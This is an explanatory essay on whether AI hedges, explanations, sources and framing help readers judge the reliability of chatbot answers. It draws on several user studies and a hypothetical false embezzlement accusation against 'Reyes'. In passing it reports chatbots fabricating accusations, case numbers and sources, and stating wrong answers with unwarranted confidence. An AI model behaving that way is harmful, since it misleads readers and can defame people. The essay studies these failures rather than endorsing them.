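To hedge the right claims, a system needs some indication of which ones are doubtful. Language models have a partial indication, because the probabilities they assign to possible answers tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the confidence readers infer from the text. The study's 301 American participants read answers to exam and trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

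When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59 to 60 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. The explanations therefore left out useful information about reliability that was available in the models' confidence. On the exam questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

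In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to vary the length of their explanations. Readers' estimates closely followed the stated certainty, but readers were also more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words). They were least confident when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. Long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In the same paired comparison, readers scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none. An invented account of the charge against Reyes would probably seem more credible if it included a courtroom, a date and a sum of money.

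Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their existing data, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This may understate the benefit of matched wording, because participants had no chance to learn that the wording was reliable. It could also overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the wording had more differences to convey than it would if the model were confident in most of its answers.

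Matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in only 33 percent of cases, while the model was right in 39 percent on the same questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer without knowing a better one. This limitation is serious in an exam but matters less for the board member reading about Reyes, who can decline to act on the accusation without knowing what happened in 2021.

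Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors. When GPT-3.5 had to hedge a correct answer about two carts that stick together after a collision, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions.

A single hedge is imprecise when an answer makes several claims. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more detailed ways to mark uncertainty with 192 people and eight medical questions, half of which the AI answered wrongly. Instead of verbal hedges, one group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red.

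Finer marking did not make people more careful. Shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. Scores for each step cut the share of answers on which people opened a link from 56 to 32 percent, perhaps because people took the scores as a sign that the answers had already been checked. No version improved accuracy. With 48 people per group, the rise in agreement could be due to chance, and the three displays looked so different that their level of detail may not explain the results. Villavicencio and colleagues also deliberately used scores like those of current systems, which often show high confidence when the AI is wrong, so the experiment is a better test of current scores than of accurate ones.

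### Explanations, contradictions and sources

Most chatbot answers give reasons, and many include links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 Americans. Each participant answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

| What Theta provided | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
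|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | -11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | -4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources had the effect a good caveat should have, increasing agreement with right answers and reducing it with wrong ones.

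Some explanations contradicted their own answers. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7 percent of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3 percent of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve questions, so the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to recognize as wrong for other reasons. But if the figure is roughly right, most people accept an answer that contradicts its own explanation. The judge in *Walters* counted ChatGPT's contradictions as a reason for a reasonable reader to be suspicious, but this experiment suggests that many actual readers would not become suspicious.

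A source helps mainly by making a claim easier to check. Checking is worthwhile when the chance that the claim is wrong, multiplied by the harm of acting on an error, outweighs the effort. A hedge makes an error seem more likely, while a link can cut the time needed to check from fifteen minutes to a few seconds. In the experiment, people given no explanation spent 1.39 minutes on wrong answers with sources and 0.89 minutes on those without. Forty-five participants wrote that they did not follow Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

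However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain some of the difference.

All of Theta's sources were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues suspect that fake sources could make wrong answers look more trustworthy, but they did not test this. Among wrong answers without explanations, adding real sources raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Fabricated sources could have the same effect on people who don't open them. In the earlier medical experiment, one participant assumed the AI's answer was right whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

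A fabricated source can also alert readers that the AI may be wrong. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants took broken links as a sign that the AI had made a mistake. Riehl, the journalist in *Walters*, looked up the invented case number and found an unrelated case. The effect of a fabricated source depends on how many readers follow the reference and how easily they can tell that it is false. A real page about a different business, like the one in the Munich case, is much harder to recognize as a false source than a missing page.

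### Opinions, reports and tone

Courts often distinguish between stating a fact, giving an opinion and repeating what others say. Researchers have given these distinctions much less attention in experiments on AI. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compares a claim that AI states as fact with the same claim framed as its opinion, and none compares a direct claim with the same claim introduced by "some reports say".

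The nearest evidence on opinion comes from an experiment in Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper. A system called ShapeBot presented its reasoning as something it "thinks" or something it "knows", and the verb affected how much people relied on it. The experiment is closer to a test of stated confidence than of opinion. Readers may also wonder what it would mean for a chatbot to hold an opinion about whether a court charged Anna Reyes, since that is a matter of record.

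Research on human speakers may not apply to AI. The same paper cites marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that first-person hedges such as "I feel like" were more persuasive than impersonal ones. In the medical experiment, the AI's first-person hedges were, if anything, less persuasive overall. A friend who writes "I feel like this restaurant is good" is reporting an experience, but a chatbot has no comparable experience of a disease or an embezzlement charge.

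The evidence on authoritative and tentative wording is much better. The trivia task and the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues both show that people rely more on an answer worded with certainty. These studies varied explicit statements such as "I am sure", but not other signs of authority, such as legal vocabulary or the layout of an official report. The effect of length suggests that readers also respond to at least some of these other signs.

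Companies can also frame the system as a whole. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed people short videos describing language models as machines, tools or companions. In the second of two experiments, with 604 participants, the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. That video might have helped someone in Riehl's position, but readers could not use it to identify which sentence to doubt in a fluent, consistent answer.

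### One accusation in four versions

The false charge against Reyes could reach a board member in any of these forms:

| Version | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | "Reyes faced an embezzlement charge in 2021." The footer reads "AI can make mistakes". |
| Hedged assertion | "I'm not sure, but it seems that Reyes faced an embezzlement charge in 2021." |
| Attributed report | "Some reports say that Reyes faced an embezzlement charge in 2021." |
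| Notice about the source | "I could not open the court's records, so I can't tell whether Reyes ever faced a charge." |

Footer disclaimers protect readers least when the claim is a bare assertion. In the experiments, footers did little unless people could recheck the reasoning, and a bare assertion gives no reasoning to check.

There is decent evidence that the hedge would lower belief in the charge, and some that it would prompt a search. How much this would help Reyes is less certain. Participants in the medical experiment had web pages that could answer their question, but a board member who searches for a charge that never existed will find nothing, which is weaker evidence than a page that contradicts the charge. Even with hedges, participants seem to have accepted about half of the wrong answers.

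The experiments on sources are only an indirect guide to how readers interpret the attributed report. "Some reports say" suggests that sources exist but gives the board member nothing to open. It could make the charge more credible without making it easier to check, which might be worse than the bare assertion. Readers may instead take the phrase as distancing the answer from a rumour. This would be easy to test. The phrase is also a poor defence under the American libel rule on repeated rumours, and it is false if no such reports exist.

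The notice about the source is the best of the four, mainly because it leaves out the accusation. It loses that advantage if the chatbot then makes the accusation anyway, as ChatGPT did with Riehl. Blanchard and colleagues list cues that have changed people's behaviour, including explicit statements that no source data exist. Their example is only one study, in a very different setting, of AI-generated customer profiles that contained made-up answers to questions for which there was no data. The reviewers also doubt that organizations' AI systems would make such statements unprompted. The notice may still leave some suspicion if the board member asked about embezzlement, because it does not clear Reyes.

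Like the footer experiments, this evidence does not show whether readers of the hedged version think the chatbot has accused Reyes of something.

### When hedges stop helping

Hedges help readers who cannot check claims tell true from false only if the system hedges false claims more often than true ones. Suppose these readers accept a share *a* of unhedged claims, and a hedge lowers acceptance by *d*, whether the claim is true or false. If the system hedges a share *t* of its true claims and *f* of its false ones, readers accept *a* − *dt* of the true claims and *a* − *df* of the false ones. Discernment, the difference between these two shares, is *d*(*f* − *t*).

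Suppose readers of the earlier chatbot, which gave 90 true answers and 10 false ones, accept 95 percent of unhedged answers and 55 percent of hedged ones. If it hedges eight of the false answers and nine of the true ones, discernment is 40 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 28 percentage points. If it hedges at random or hedges everything, *f* equals *t* and discernment is zero. When every answer begins with "I'm not sure, but", the phrase is no more informative than the footer. A system that hedged its true answers more often than its false ones would do harm, because readers would accept a larger share of the false answers than of the true ones.

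Stronger wording doesn't help if hedges are no more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones, because a larger *d* multiplied by zero is still zero. The medical experiment is an exception. Its random hedges helped because participants could check the answer by searching and the AI was often wrong.

Providers have reasons to hedge too much or too little. If courts credited hedges as the *Walters* judge credited warnings, a cautious company could attach one to every sentence. But hedging can put customers off. In the medical experiment, people were less willing to use the system when half of its answers had first-person hedges, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may also encourage overconfidence, because people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations.

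*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) shows how a developer could penalize boilerplate when testing a medical chatbot. On its five-point scale, a generic "please consult a doctor" that ignores the specific uncertainty scores 2. To score 5, an answer must separate what is established from what is merely possible, explain the main sources of doubt and, where relevant, identify a step that would reduce that doubt. A developer would still have to compare the hedges with actual errors to know whether the hedges were in the right places.

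Even well-placed hedges can make the false answers they miss more believable, much like the implied truth effect for labels. In the example above, 83 answers carry no hedge and only two are false, so readers would be right to trust unhedged answers more than before. One participant in the medical experiment already assumed that the AI was usually correct when it "seemed confident". If the charge against Reyes were one of the two false answers without a hedge, the board would have more reason to believe it than if the chatbot had never hedged.
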